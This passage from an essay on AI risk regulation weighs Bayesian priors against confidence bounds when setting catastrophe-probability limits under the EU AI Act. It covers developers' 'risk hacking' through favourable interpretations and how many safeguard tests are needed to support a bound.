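*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that the Act does not even specify what the probability of harm refers to. Harm may be very improbable in one conversation with an AI system but quite probable over a year. If each conversation independently causes a disaster with probability one in a trillion and there are a billion conversations a day, the probability of at least one disaster in a year is about 31%.

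They also treat the handling of uncertainty as a choice that the rules have yet to make. A cautious regulator could use the upper end of a confidence interval, and one who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation could use the lower end. The three-factor system shows how much depends on this choice:

| Figure compared with the limit of 10⁻⁴ | Log-uniform priors | Uniform priors |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
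| Mean | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 95th percentile | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

Under either prior, the system passes if the regulator uses the 5th percentile and fails if it uses the 95th. The choice of prior changes the result only if the regulator uses the mean. So, as in the Sandia problem, a Bayesian who wants to settle disputes by agreeing on a prior must also get agreement on which feature of the distribution to compare with the limit.

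Gasiola and colleagues warn that developers who assess their own systems may choose whatever interpretation gives the lowest risk, which they call "risk hacking". A developer who uses observed frequencies as probabilities, for example, has a reason to collect little data, because a harm that never appears in the data gets a probability of 0. The alternatives give different incentives:

| Tests, none with harm | Observed frequency | Mean with a uniform prior | 95% upper confidence bound |
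|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.0098 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |

With either a fixed prior or an upper confidence bound, a developer has to test more to get a lower figure. The lower confidence bound is 0 in every row and has the same fault as the observed frequency. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which makes a favourable choice harder to conceal. However, a regulator who receives one passing and one failing estimate still has to decide which to follow.

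### Why a Bayesian would still want one number

A developer has to decide whether to release a system, and a regulator whether to intervene, long before anyone has settled the values of a, s₁ and s₂. They can't leave the decision open, so some default takes effect. If the default is to refuse any system whose upper bound exceeds the limit, the three-factor system fails even if everyone involved thinks the worst case is absurd. If the default is to permit any system whose lower bound is below the limit, the system passes, and would still pass if the experts learned that every factor was at least 0.04. When the dependence between the safeguards is unknown, the lower bound is 0, so a regulator using this second default could never refuse a system.

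Rules that weigh the two ends have the same problem. With the weighted mix, the regulator would permit the system if the weight on the worst case were below about 0.1, or below 0.01 if the dependence is unknown. Hardly anyone has a considered view on whether that weight should be 0.05 or 0.15. A Bayesian can argue that the regulator will therefore rely on a private opinion about the true value, and should write that opinion down as a prior that others can criticise.

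Bayesians also argue that forecasts can be scored. Scoring can work for parts of the estimate, but not for the catastrophe itself. A thousand accident-free years would favour the estimate of 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ over 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ by odds of only about 1.1 to 1. If the first safeguard really fails 3.9% of the time, however, 1,000 realistic tests would typically favour a forecast of 3.9% over one of 5.5% by about 15 to 1. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before experiments that compare what people can do with and without AI. This would test some of their estimates in the same way.

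The argument is good for the safeguards but much weaker for a, because laboratory tests can't show how many people will attempt an attack. Even for the safeguards, a test may not resemble a real attempt by someone who adapts when the first approach fails. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume a fixed method of attack and a fixed defence, although both change constantly.

### Why bounds have more appeal here than for satellites

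The satellite operators could check their prior against thousands of encounters. Nobody can do that for a prior on AI catastrophes, so a mistaken one may go uncorrected indefinitely. Experts also disagree. In one of the checks Murray and colleagues report, the language model's estimates agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts, which implies that the groups differed. A single averaged figure would hide this disagreement from the regulator.

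The most important argument specific to AI is that the developer often chooses the prior. Priors within the ranges the experts accept can produce any figure between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. A developer doesn't need an unusual one, because the log-uniform prior is a standard choice and happens to give a figure that meets the limit. Jackson and colleagues expect strong commercial and geopolitical pressure on developers to present their risks as low. Once the ranges are fixed, using bounds prevents developers from lowering the result through their choice of prior.

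The developer may still influence the ranges. Lowering the top of each from 0.1 to 0.04 reduces the upper bound to 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, and the system passes. A defender of bounds can reply that "the filter never misses more than 4% of attempts" is a definite claim that an outsider can try to refute, whereas no single result refutes a prior. A Bayesian can reply that the regulator could prescribe the prior, which would be just as effective at preventing the developer from choosing a favourable one. Both replies are reasonable, and they suggest that the conflict of interest depends more on who supplies the judgements than on their form. Participants in the workshop similarly argued that an organisation that provides services to a developer should not later audit it.

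Testing the two safeguards together would help under either approach. If a is at most 0.1, the system meets the limit as long as both safeguards fail together in no more than one attempt in 1,000. If at least one safeguard worked in each of about 3,000 realistic simulated attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound for joint failure would be at that level. This requires no prior for s₁ or s₂ and no assumption that the safeguards fail independently. Testing them separately would take about 2,800 fewer attempts. About 100 passes each would support an upper bound of 3% on each safeguard's failure probability, and 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.03 is below the limit, but multiplying the bounds this way is valid only if the two fail independently.
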